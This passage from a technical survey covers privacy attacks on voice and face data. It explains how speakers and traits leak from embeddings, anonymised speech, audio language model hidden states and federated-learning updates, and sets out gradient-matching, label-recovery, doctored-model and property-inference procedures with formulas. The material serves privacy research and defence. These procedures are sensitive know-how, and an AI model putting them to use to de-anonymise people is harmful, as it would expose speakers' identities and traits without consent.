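This loss does not penalize the network for encoding gender or age, and both help to tell speakers apart. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites earlier work in which a linear classifier predicted gender from speech embeddings with over 99.8% accuracy, and a regression estimated age with an average error of about 4.9 years. For the ArcFace embeddings in the previous section, a linear classifier predicted gender with only 65% accuracy, and the attacker needed a neural network.

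### Encoders built for other purposes

WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled speech, for instance by predicting hidden stretches of it. Whisper learns to transcribe speech. Developers use all four as general-purpose sources of speech features.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, averaged each layer's output over a clip and trained a small classifier to identify the speaker. With 20 Mandarin speakers, where chance is 5%, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 97.5% for Whisper to 99.8% for WavLM. The best layer was always among the first five, but the last layers still gave 92.0% to 95.3%. Layer depth mattered more with 98 speakers, where WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in its early layers to about 76% in its last four. The classifier was trained on clips of all these speakers, so the results apply to an attacker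 who already has labelled clips of every possible speaker.

Speakers remained identifiable after compression. When the researchers reduced WavLM's best layer to eight numbers per clip, the classifier still identified which of the 20 speakers was talking 85.3% of the time. They also tried tokens, which replace each short frame of HuBERT's output with the number of the nearest cluster centre. With tokens from the first layer, counting how often each number occurred was enough to identify the speaker 60.2% of the time with 50 clusters and 94.0% with 1,000. This suggests one reason why HuBERT encodes the speaker. It is trained to predict cluster numbers for hidden stretches of speech, and if different speakers tend to fall into different clusters, recognising the voice makes the prediction easier.

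Listening tests would miss some of this leakage. Zhou and colleagues removed the sound below 8 kHz from voice clips and asked 45 people to rate how similar the voices in each pair were, from 1 to 5. Filtered pairs from the same speaker scored 1.24, well below the 2.29 for unfiltered pairs from different speakers. Yet a classifier using only the 16–20 kHz band identified the correct speaker out of 98 in 42.8% of cases.

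Choosing a late layer does not reliably protect the speaker's identity either, because *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) found that speaker information reappears in the final layers of some encoders. Deleting directions, as George and colleagues did for faces, looks more promising. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) found that wav2vec 2.0 represents speakers and speech sounds along largely perpendicular directions, so an operator might be able to delete the speaker directions with little damage to the words. But an attacker with a nonlinear classifier might still recover the speaker from what remains.

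### An audit of sound-recognition embeddings

Smart speakers and wearables may also run networks that recognise everyday sounds, such as an alarm or a cough, and send embeddings to the cloud instead of the audio. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) tested four such encoders. CLAP was trained to match recordings with written descriptions, while PANNs, AST and YAMNet were trained to label sounds.

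The attacker gets one two-second clip of each of five people, fits a logistic regression to the embeddings of those clips, and uses it to identify the speaker of new clips. For gender, the attacker trains a similar classifier on 75% of all the clips and predicts the speaker's gender in the rest. Another measure, which needs no attacker, estimates the mutual information between each embedding and an ECAPA-TDNN embedding of the same clip, which is roughly how much one reveals about the other.

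| Encoder | Numbers in the embedding | Speaker (chance 0.20) | Gender (chance 0.50) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 512 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.448 |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.325 |
| AST | 768 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.276 |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.264 |

The speaker and gender columns show balanced accuracy. CLAP has the shortest vector and leaks the most, so a shorter embedding is not necessarily safer.

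The test used only 100 clips, from three men and two women. Chhaglani split the clips at random for the gender test, so the same people could appear in training and testing, and CLAP's perfect score may only mean that the classifier learned five voices. The clips come from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves on their own equipment, so some of the speaker identification may depend on microphones and rooms. The two measures rank the encoders in the same order, but with four encoders that would happen by chance one time in 24, and the gap between PANNs and AST is small compared with the variation between repeats. The audit is good evidence against assuming that an embedding is anonymous because the audio is gone, but it gives little basis for choosing an encoder or predicting how an attack would fare against thousands of people.

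### Attacks on anonymised speech

An operator can also disguise the voice before computing or sharing anything. Voice anonymisation systems keep the words of a recording and resynthesise them in another voice. In VoxGuard, Tsaprazlis and colleagues attacked one such system, which extracts the pitch and a coarse code for the speech sounds, combines them with the embedding of a substitute speaker, and generates new audio.

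The attacker can run the anonymiser and has up to 200 anonymised clips of a known person. The attacker compares ECAPA-TDNN embeddings to decide whether another anonymised clip comes from the same person. An off-the-shelf ECAPA-TDNN was almost useless for this. Even with 200 clips, its EER was 47% to 48%, and it identified fewer than 0.5% of targets at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. An organisation that tested its anonymiser only this way would conclude that it worked.

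The researchers then fine-tuned the network on anonymised speech from one collection and attacked another. They scored each new clip both against the average of the known person's embeddings and against the single embedding that matched best. The table gives percentages for the fine-tuned attacker.

| Known clips | Scoring | EER | True positives at 1 in 1,000 | True positives at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
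| 30 | Average | 36.3 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 30 | Best match | 35.1 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| 200 | Average | 36.5 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| 200 | Best match | 20.8 | 58.7 | 52.8 |

With 200 clips, switching to the best match raised the true-positive rate from 1.2% to 58.7%. Tsaprazlis and colleagues report these figures in their text for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but their results table lists them under 1 in 1,000 and lists 0.28% and 52.8% under 1 in 10,000. Either way, the increase is about fiftyfold or more.

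Averaging fails here because it dilutes a rare close match. Suppose a new clip has a similarity of 0.9 with one of a person's 30 known clips and 0.2 with the other 29. The mean is 0.22, lower than the 0.25 of a stranger whose 30 clips all score 0.25. Using the best match instead gives the person 0.9 and the stranger 0.25. Close matches may occur partly because two clips come from the same recording session and share a manner of speaking or a background. The experiment did not separate these effects from the voice itself.

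At 200 clips the EER fell from 36.5% to 20.8%, which reflects some of the improvement. At 30 clips it barely changed, although the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 rose a hundredfold. The EER depends only on whether each pair scores above or below one threshold, and at that threshold the attacker is wrong about a third of the time. A pair already above the threshold can rise to the top of the ranking without changing the EER, whereas the true-positive rate at 1 in 10,000 depends only on the pairs at the top.

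Other evaluations have found similar gaps. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) tested five real-time anonymisers on 223 speakers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two had similar equal error rates, between 32% and 39% depending on the recognition network. But a search ranked the right person first 12.3% of the time for one and 3.0% for the other, compared with 0.48% for random guessing.

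A high EER can also come from a flaw in the test. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* compares two anonymisers with EERs of 40.8% and 40.9%. In a search among 40 speakers, an attacker ranked the right one first 69.4% of the time for the first system and 4.6% for the second. The researchers suspect that the first system resynthesised the known clips in the speaker's own voice and disguised only the others. The official test compares the known clips with the others, so this mismatch would produce a high EER. Their search avoided the problem by mixing the two groups.

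Hiding a speaker's identity may not hide their traits. Tsaprazlis and colleagues report that logistic regression separated genders and accents almost perfectly on anonymised speech, although comparing embeddings by cosine similarity gave nearly random results. They give no exact figures for the logistic regression. They also selected substitute voices by gender and accent, so the classifier may partly have detected the substitute's traits rather than the original speaker's.

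*Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* (Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson, 2026) argues that even wrong guesses can do harm if they are consistent. An attacker who always mistakes a speaker for an elderly Scottish woman can still use that profile to link the speaker's clips. *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) warns that overall statistics can miss such patterns. If an anonymiser gave every man a woman's voice and every woman a man's, a group with equal numbers of men and women would still appear to be half male, but anyone who knew the rule could recover each person's gender.

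### Speech inside language models

Many earlier voice assistants transcribed speech and passed only the text to a language model. *The Model Hears You* points out that newer audio language models process the sound directly, which preserves details that a transcript would drop and creates a risk that someone could infer the speaker's identity. The models' hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes) can reveal the speaker to anyone who stores or receives them.

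Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, measured this leakage in Moshi and SALM-Duplex, which listen and speak at the same time. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN attacker on hidden states from one set of audiobook recordings and tested it on others. The table shows the attacker's EER in percent, and a lower EER means more leakage. "All layers" is the result for the average over layers, and the last column shows the same measurement with anonymisation.

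| Model and speech encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers | All layers, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, audio codec | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 36.9 |
| SALM-Duplex, audio codec | 7.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 41.0 |
| SALM-Duplex, transcription encoder | 24.6 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 34.6 |

How much the embeddings revealed about the speaker depended heavily on the encoder. An audio codec keeps the voice because it has to reproduce the sound faithfully, whereas an encoder taken from a transcription system can discard much of it. Speakers were harder to identify from deeper layers in SALM-Duplex, but in Moshi they could be identified about as well from the last layer as from the first.

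Anonymisation made the models' text answers 7% to 22% less similar in meaning to reference answers, by one measure, and slowed processing from at least 17 times real-time speed to about twice real-time speed. The protection also weakened as conversations grew longer. Kuzmin and colleagues regard the leakage their attacker found as a lower bound, and they did not report true positives at low false-positive rates. Given the VoxGuard results, an EER of 41% is weak evidence that an attacker could never identify anyone with confidence.

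*Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines* (Sepanta and Brutti, 2026) tested whether a classifier could recover speakers' demographic and emotional attributes at successive stages of a pipeline, and then tried to mask selected attributes. Both the leakage and the success of the masking varied with the stage and the attribute, so testing one attribute at one stage does not show that the whole pipeline is free of leakage.

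*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul et al., 2026) measured how easily several traits could be read from the 48 layers of Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate speech encoder. Speaker identity and gender were easiest to read in the early and middle layers. In the deeper layers, identity became much harder to read, while gender and pitch remained easier to read than identity.

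Their pitch results also show that a simple audit can miss information. Gemma-4-12B turns each 40 milliseconds of sound into a vector with a single linear step. A linear probe (a small classifier or regression fitted to a frozen network's vectors) explained none of the variation in pitch from these input vectors, but 93% of it four layers later. The later layers receive no other information about the sound, so the input vectors must have contained the pitch in a form that the probe could not recover. An operator who checked only the inputs with such a probe would wrongly conclude that they contain no pitch information.

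### Removing gender, age and accent

Olijslager and colleagues tried to remove traits while training a speaker encoder. They used recordings of 11,209 people from Common Voice and kept the test speakers separate from the training speakers. They trained the encoder without speaker labels, using pairs of altered versions of the same clip that differed in cropping, noise and volume. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar embeddings and to give other clips different ones.

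Three small classifiers, the adversaries, meanwhile try to read gender, age group and accent from the embedding. They improve in the usual way, but a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient that they send back to the encoder. With step size η, the encoder's weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ − η (∇L_speaker − λ ∇L_traits)

The first term makes two versions of one clip more alike. The second term changes the encoder to increase the adversaries' errors, and λ sets the strength of this term. After training, the researchers discarded the adversaries and fitted new linear and neural classifiers to measure what information remained.

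| λ | EER | Gender, linear | Gender, neural | Age, neural | Accent, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | about 20 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 44.8 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 40.1 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

All figures are percentages, and the trait columns show accuracy. The table leaves out two weaker settings because the paper reports the same gender figures for them as for the unprotected embeddings.

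Removal worked partially for gender but failed for age and accent, which the neural classifier predicted slightly better after removal than before. Removal also doubled the EER, to a level at which the embedding is of little use for verification. Some loss of verification accuracy is unavoidable, as it was for faces. The gender figures are hard to interpret because about 80% of the speakers are men and the paper reports plain instead of balanced accuracy, so a score of 67.5% does not show that the gender signal is gone.

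The researchers also tried a stricter design that splits the embedding into one part for the traits and another for everything else, and uses only the second part for verification. A linear classifier predicted gender from that part with 58% to 70% accuracy, but verification failed, with EERs between 41% and 69%. As with some of the face methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested, the vectors revealed less mainly because they had lost most of their information about the person.

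These failures do not prove that traits are harder to remove from voices than from faces, because the voice encoder was weak to begin with. TEMPER started with a strong face recogniser and reduced gender leakage to 55% while losing about five points of recognition. The encoder of Olijslager and colleagues had an EER of about 20% before any removal, whereas the standard attack network in the VoicePrivacy tests reaches 4.6% on undisguised speech. A stronger encoder might be able to lose more identity information and still recognise speakers.

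## Identifying a speaker from a model update

In federated learning a client sends changed weights instead of recordings or embeddings. The weights still carry a trace of the speaker, because training on one person's speech adapts the model to that person. Take a layer that computes z = Wx + b from its input x. For one short frame of speech, the gradient for row i of W is

∂L/∂Wᵢ = δᵢ x, with δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

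where L is the loss and δᵢ is the error signal for output i. An update is therefore a sum of the inputs that the layer received, weighted by the model's errors. A speech recogniser that has trained on hundreds of voices already copes with what they have in common, so many of its remaining errors come from what is unusual about the new speaker, such as an accent or a very high voice. Two sets of recordings from the same person should cause similar errors on similar inputs, and so move the weights in similar directions.

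The result of this local training, before the server averages it with anything else, is a personalised model.

### Comparing two personalised models

Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, tested whether an attacker can tell when two personalised models come from the same person. The attacker has the global model, a known speaker's personalised model and an unknown speaker's, but no recordings of either speaker. The attacker compares how the models respond to the same speech, called indicator data, rather than comparing their millions of weights. The indicator data can come from anybody.

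1. Run the indicator speech through the global model g and the personalised model s, and record the outputs a of one hidden layer for every frame t.
2. Subtract one from the other: Δₛ,ₜ = aₛ,ₜ − a_g,ₜ. This shows how fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that frame.
3. Over all T frames, compute the mean and standard deviation of each entry:

μₛ = (1/T) Σₜ Δₛ,ₜ  σₛ = √[ (1/T) Σₜ (Δₛ,ₜ − μₛ)² ]

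4. Do the same for the other personalised model k, and compare the two:

ρ(s, k) = ‖μₛ − μₖ‖ / (‖μₛ‖ ‖μₖ‖) + 10 · ‖σₛ − σₖ‖ / (‖σₛ‖ ‖σₖ‖)

The paper calls ρ a similarity score, but it behaves like a distance, so a low value suggests the same speaker.

Suppose the layer has one unit and the indicator speech has two frames, for which the global model outputs 5 and 6. Model A outputs 6 and 9. The differences are 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Model B's differences are 1.25 and 3.75 (mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.25), and model C's are 0 and 10 (mean 5, standard deviation 5). Then

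ρ(A, B) = 0.5/(2 × 2.5) + 10 × 0.25/(1 × 1.25) = 2.1

ρ(A, C) = 3/(2 × 5) + 10 × 4/(1 × 5) = 8.3

and the attacker would guess that A and B belong to the same person.

The experiment used TED-LIUM 3, a collection of 452 hours of TED talks by about 2,000 speakers. Tomashenko and colleagues trained a global speech recogniser on 200 hours of speech from 880 of these speakers, then fine-tuned separate copies, each on about four minutes of speech from one other speaker. Most of these other speakers had two personalised models, trained on different parts of their speech. The indicator data was 32 minutes of speech from another 32 speakers.

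The main test covered the models of 634 speakers and compared roughly 500 same-speaker pairs (the paper reports both 463 and 564) with 10,000 different-speaker pairs. The equal error rate was 0.86% at the first of the recogniser's 13 hidden layers, 7.11% at the fifth and 20.51% at the last. At the first layer's threshold, a match multiplies the odds that two models come from the same speaker by about 115. But the 0.86% rate corresponds to only four or five missed pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain.

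The researchers also trained a neural network to do the comparison. It takes the differences Δ frame by frame and learns to identify the speaker, using 1,300 personalised models from 736 people. After training, it turns any personalised model into a speaker embedding. None of the test speakers were in the training data.

| Attack | EER at layer 1 (%) | EER at layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and standard deviations | 0.86 | 7.11 |
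| Trained network | 12.31 | 1.94 |

Training helped a lot at layer 5 but hurt at layer 1. Tomashenko and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted at layer 1, where there is so much information about speakers that the network could learn its 736 training speakers without learning to distinguish speakers outside the training set.

### Was it the voice?

An EER below 1% would be good even for a system that works from the voice recording itself, which is a reason to look for shortcuts. Two are plausible.

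Along with 40 numbers describing each frame, the recogniser received an i-vector, which summarises the speaker in 100 numbers and helps the recogniser adjust to the voice. If this vector v stays constant while the model trains on one person, then by the gradient formula above, each training step changes the first-layer weights that connect v to unit i by a multiple of v. However many steps the client takes, the total change to these weights would also be a multiple of v, the vector designed to describe the speaker.

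Tomashenko and colleagues suspect that the i-vectors explain their surprising first-layer result. Consistent with this, at layer 1 the standard deviations alone gave the lowest EER, while the means were among the least informative of any layer. If the weights contain a copy of v, the layer's response should change by different amounts for different indicator speakers, depending on how similar their i-vectors are to v. This variation would affect the standard deviation, but much of it could cancel in the mean. The fifth layer also receives information that started in the i-vector, so testing that layer does not exclude the i-vector's influence either.

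The other shortcut is the recording session. The collection has about 13 minutes of speech per speaker, roughly the length of one talk, and the paper does not report that a speaker's two models came from different talks. For many speakers, both models were probably trained on recordings with the same microphone, hall, audience and topic. Two different speakers' models come from different talks, so an attacker who recognised the hall would do well on this test without recognising anybody's voice.

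How much this matters depends on the attack. A server that wants to recognise the same phone in two rounds can use traces of the microphone as well as the voice. Someone who wants to link a phone's update to a speech its owner gave on stage has to rely on the voice, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about that attack. A better test would compare two models of the same speaker, trained on recordings from different days and different microphones.

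### Matching a model to recordings

In a follow-up, *Federated Learning for ASR Based on wav2vec 2.0*, Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2023) removed the i-vectors by building the recogniser on wav2vec 2.0, which takes only raw audio. They simulated federated training with 1,943 TED speakers as clients, 20 of whom took part in each round. They also gave the attacker a more practical task, which was to determine whether an anonymous personalised model from one round came from a known person, using the global model that it started from and about five minutes of that person's recordings.

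The attacker first fine-tunes the global model on the recordings, which gives a second personalised model. From there the attack is nearly the same as before, except that it uses only the means and compares them by cosine similarity:

ρ = cos(μ_anonymous, μ_known)

This is much closer to what a curious server could do, since recordings of a suspect are easier to find than a labelled model.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack on rounds 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30. In hidden layers 2 to 6, the EER ranged from 5% to 20% across rounds. If the attacker knows that a suspect is one of the 20 clients in a round, a match would be right about half the time at an EER of 5%, and about one time in six at 20%. Lower layers leaked more on average than upper ones, as in the earlier study. These results show that the leak does not depend on i-vectors, although the much lower figure of 0.86% may depend on them.

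The EER generally rose in later rounds, which is weak evidence that the leak fades as training goes on. Each round had on average only 15 same-speaker trials, so one extra miss raises the miss rate by nearly seven percentage points. The privacy test also stopped at round 30, while the recogniser was most accurate at round 85. If the leak does fade, a likely reason is that a better global model makes fewer errors on each new speaker and so changes less.

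Another result in the paper makes it unlikely that the clients' updates were all alike even then. At round 85, fine-tuning still improved the model on the client's own held-out speech, while the average word error rate on a general test set rose from 10.92% to 13.04%. Fine-tuning was still adapting the model to each client's speech, so the updates probably kept some trace of the speaker or the talk. The recording-session problem also remains, because the known recordings probably came from the same talks as the training data.

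These identity results are from 2021 and 2023 and have no clear replication on newer speech models. In the closest successor, *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues infer traits such as accent from weight changes in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, but do not try to identify the speaker.

### Rebuilding data from a gradient

An attacker can also try to recover the recording itself and then run ordinary speaker recognition on it. The usual method is gradient matching. The attacker invents an input, computes the gradient it would have produced, and keeps changing it until that gradient resembles the one the client sent. With g for the client's gradient, y for the label and x′ for the invented input, the attacker solves

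x* = argmin over x′ of [ D(∇L(x′, y), g) + λ R(x′) ]

D measures the distance between the two gradients, often as one minus their cosine similarity. R penalises inputs that look unnatural, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search typically starts from random noise and takes thousands of steps.

It goes better if the attacker finds the label first, and for a single example this is easy. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, set out the reason. In a standard classifier, the gradient for the output of class c is

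∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Only the correct class gets a negative value. If a model gives "yes", "no" and "stop" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the client said "no", the gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). The last layer's bias gradient contains exactly these numbers. In a network that learns to name speakers, the label is the speaker, so the attacker gets the speaker's class without reconstructing any sound.

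In a batch, the contributions of different examples add up, so the signs are no longer reliable. The attacker can still estimate how many examples belong to each class by adding up the predicted probabilities for that class and subtracting the summed gradient. But the attacker has to guess the probabilities without having the inputs.

For some layers, an attacker can calculate the input directly from the gradients, without any search. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a single input x, the weight gradient of unit i in a fully connected layer is δᵢx and the bias gradient is δᵢ, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If the weight gradient is (0.6, 0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (3, 1). For a batch, the same division gives only a weighted combination of the inputs that activated the unit.

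### Speech from gradients

Speech models usually receive a compact description of the sound instead of the waveform, so an attacker has to rebuild the description and then turn it back into audio. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with one-second voice commands and a small network that recognises ten words. Each gradient came from one clip and one training step.

The experiments used two kinds of input. A mel-spectrogram records the energy in a set of frequency bands over time. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) condense this into numbers describing the overall shape of the spectrum. An ECAPA-TDNN speaker-verification model compared the rebuilt audio for each of 400 clips with two reference signals. The table shows how often it judged the speaker to be the same.

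| Input to the network | Compared with audio rebuilt from the true features | Compared with the original recording |
|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 99.25% | 90.5% |
| MFCCs | 16% | 2.5% |

Audio rebuilt from the true features is the best the attacker could get with that conversion method. The 99.25% therefore shows that recovering the features from the gradient lost almost nothing, while the 90.5% also includes the damage from converting a spectrogram back into sound. The paper does not report how often clips from different speakers passed, so the pass rates don't give the odds of a correct identification.

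Audio rebuilt from the true MFCCs was about as intelligible as audio rebuilt from true mel-spectrograms, so the low MFCC figures reflect the search's failure to recover the MFCCs from the gradients. They do not show that MFCCs protect the speaker. Li and colleagues suggest that the wide range of MFCC values made the search harder. An earlier attack with a different search succeeded with MFCCs.

*A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that identifies speakers from the gradients of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences. The usual search for a matching input needs second derivatives, which took too much computation with DeepSpeech's loss function. The attack instead tries 128 random changes to the input at each step, keeps those that bring the gradients closer together, and adds them up. Rebuilding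 a clip of up to four seconds took three to six hours on one processor. Dang and colleagues then ran a speaker-identification network directly on the rebuilt MFCCs, without converting them to audio.

The network ranked the right person first among 2,484 speakers for 34% of 600 reconstructed clips, compared with 0.04% by chance. It did so for only 42% of the original clips, so the reconstructions kept most of the information it could use to identify speakers. For reconstructions of longer clips (3.5 to 4 seconds), the rate was 24%. The attacker had five other clips of every candidate.

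The attacker also knew the transcript and the length of the clip. A rough estimate of the length was sometimes enough, but without the transcript the reconstruction failed. Needing the transcript is less of an obstacle for a wake phrase, which is the same for everybody. For other speech, the attacker may be able to recover some of the text from the gradient. Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*, recovered labels for both speech recognition and image classification, and found that this made existing reconstruction methods more effective.

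Averaging gradients over several clips weakened the attack quickly. On 200 clips lasting one to two seconds, the success rates were:

| Clips in the batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right speaker ranked first | 40% | 37% | 19% | 5% |

Taking several training steps on one clip weakened the attack less. After eight steps it still succeeded 24.5% of the time, even with a search that used less computation by trying only eight changes at a time. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units in the network, nearly stopped the attack. Switching off 10% of units cut the success rate on the full set from 34% to 0.8%, because the attacker did not know which units were off. All of these tests used a recogniser with random initial weights, which the face and image experiments below suggest is the easy case for an attacker.

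*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (2024) describes an attack that recovers mel-spectrograms from a small diagnostic network and turns them into audio with a neural voice synthesiser. The synthesiser was trained on recordings of one woman reading aloud, so some of the voice in natural-sounding output might be hers instead of the patient's. It is therefore important to check the speaker as well as the sound.

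### Faces from gradients

Most gradient-matching research uses images and usually measures how closely the pixels match, not whether anyone could identify the person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did compare faces in *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*. They looked for one face that represents the whole batch instead of trying to recover every photograph. This approach suits a phone whose pictures mostly show its owner.

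The attack targeted the gradient computed from 30 photographs of one person on an untrained network for rating attractiveness. At each step, it made 30 altered copies of a candidate face, for example by blurring it or changing its colours, and compared their average gradient with the target gradient. A diffusion model kept the candidate looking like a face.

Across 50 celebrities, every reconstruction contained a detectable face. Measured with face embeddings, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.574 to the person's real photographs, compared with 0.711 between the real photographs themselves. With 100 photographs of each of seven people, the similarity was 0.586, so a larger batch did not obviously reduce it. These results are suggestive, but the study reports no similarity score for strangers, so 0.574 could mean a recognisable likeness or just a face of the same general type.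 The reconstructions also tend towards the average of the photographs, so the results depend on how much the photographs vary.

*Beyond Gradients* (2022) compared face reconstructions from a new attack with those from a rival attack and found that the new attack's were closer to the original faces in 19 of 28 cases. This comparison does not show whether either attack would pick the right person from a gallery.

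A realistic face is especially weak evidence of leakage when the attacker uses an image generator. Guo, Wang and colleagues (*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, 2025) replaced a client's gradient with random noise in one such attack. The attack still produced plausible pictures of the right category, because it already had the label and the generator supplied the remaining detail.

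### Large batches and many local steps

The successful reconstructions above mostly rely on one gradient from a few examples and an untrained model. Real federated training is harder to attack on all three counts. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the reconstruction error that includes a term proportional to

√(B · C · H · W)

for a batch of B images with C colour channels, height H and width W. Going from one image to 64 multiplies this term by eight, and going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies it by seven. The proof assumes a search problem with a single smooth valley, which neural networks do not provide, so the formula is only a rough guide. Their experiments did show the same trends. They also found that trained models are harder to attack, because different examples produce more similar gradients, and so are larger networks. One image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50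 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18.

Guo and colleagues also attacked federated averaging, in which each client takes many local steps. The attack reached a structural similarity of 0.13 to 0.23 when the attacker treated the whole update as a single gradient, and 0.30 to 0.53 when the attacker knew the client's training settings and simulated its steps. They conclude that federated averaging resists this type of attack. However, the server's operator often chooses the training settings, so the higher range is more relevant when the operator is the attacker.

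Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks in simulated federated training. In the easier setting, each client made one pass over about 500 small pictures in batches of ten, so an update combined at least 40 steps. The best of the ordinary gradient-matching attacks recovered a few vaguely recognisable pictures. With ten times as much data per client, it produced only blocks of colour, and it also failed with batches of 50 or five passes over the data.

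In one exception, an attack recovered good images without tampering with the model, but the network was very simple and each client had only about 50 pictures. Phones often hold little data, and the median phone in Google's wake-phrase training had 175 clips, so the failures on clients with a lot of data do not prove that those with little are safe.

They also don't carry over to the indicator-data attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, clients made 20 passes over their data before sending anything, and the attacker could still link models to speakers. This makes sense because combining many gradients blurs the individual clips but reinforces whatever they share, which on a personal phone includes the speaker. Both kinds of attack do, however, require the server to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

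Reconstruction attacks are also becoming less limited. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of building blocks behind mixed data, and largely overcomes the batch-size problems of an earlier attack in which an honest-but-curious server reconstructs data exactly. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) trains a generator to turn gradients directly into data and reports that it works even when the gradients are inaccurate, but the attacker has to inject data through a compromised client. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026) lists recovery from large batches and leakage accumulated over many rounds among the established lines of attack.

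A server that breaks the protocol can recover far more. Diana and colleagues recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples exactly. Their server sends the client a doctored model and shifts one unit's bias slightly from round to round. Whenever the shift causes exactly one more example to activate the unit, the difference between two rounds' gradients isolates that example's contribution. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as described earlier, then recovers the example. Diana and colleagues tested the attack on images and tabular data, not speech. It also needs many rounds with the same client, which must send a single gradient over its whole dataset each time. A phone that runs federated averaging with several local steps does not send such a gradient.

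## Inferring traits, and a person's presence, from model updates

A model update can reveal a person's traits even if the attacker cannot identify them. Training on people who share an accent or a vocal range probably moves the weights in partly similar directions. In property inference, the attacker uses this similarity to try to learn whether the data behind an update has a certain property, such as coming from female speakers, even if that property is unrelated to the model's task.

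*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that property inference is seldom a risk to individuals, because it usually concerns a whole training set, such as whether most of its faces are of white men. The paper makes an exception for federated learning when a client holds the data of one person or a few. For example, if every clip on a phone comes from its owner, inferring a property of the clips reveals a trait of that person.

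The attack has four steps:

1. Collect images or recordings with the property and others without it.
2. Take the global model that the clients received, train it on a batch with the property, and keep the resulting update. Do the same for many batches of both kinds.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart.
4. Apply the classifier to the real client's update.

For a general trait such as gender, the auxiliary data in step 1 can come from strangers. To find out whether a particular person appears in a client's photographs, the attacker needs pictures of that person, but they don't have to be the ones on the client.

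### Finding one person in a batch of photographs

In earlier property inference, attackers looked for features of a whole class in a model. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that updates reveal properties unrelated to the model's task. Their attacker is a fellow client, which can work out the target's update from successive global models when there are only two participants.

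In the main face experiment, the two participants trained a model to tell men from women. They split 18,809 photographs of 100 people evenly between them. Each update was the gradient from one batch, normally of 32 photographs. Half of the target's batches included photographs of a particular person, and the attacker had to identify those batches. The attacker shortened each gradient by keeping only the largest value in each block of neighbouring numbers, then classified it with 50 decision trees.

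The paper's introduction gives an AUC of 0.9 for batches in which half the photographs showed other people, but the detailed results vary more. At that proportion, Melis and colleagues report an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people they tested. The AUC approached 1 when the person appeared in more of the batch. The attacker's and the target's pictures of the person came from an even split of the same collection, so some may have been taken at the same events.

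General traits were easier to detect, at least when every photograph in a batch shared them. With another collection, the attacker used updates to a gender classifier to infer whether the people in a batch were black (AUC 1.0), wore sunglasses (1.0) or wore eyeglasses (0.94). Gender and being labelled black were almost uncorrelated in that data (−0.005), so the attacker was not simply inferring the label from gender. Melis and colleagues found that the network's lower layers grouped images by such traits even though the network was trained to classify gender. Song and Shmatikov observed something similar in finished models.

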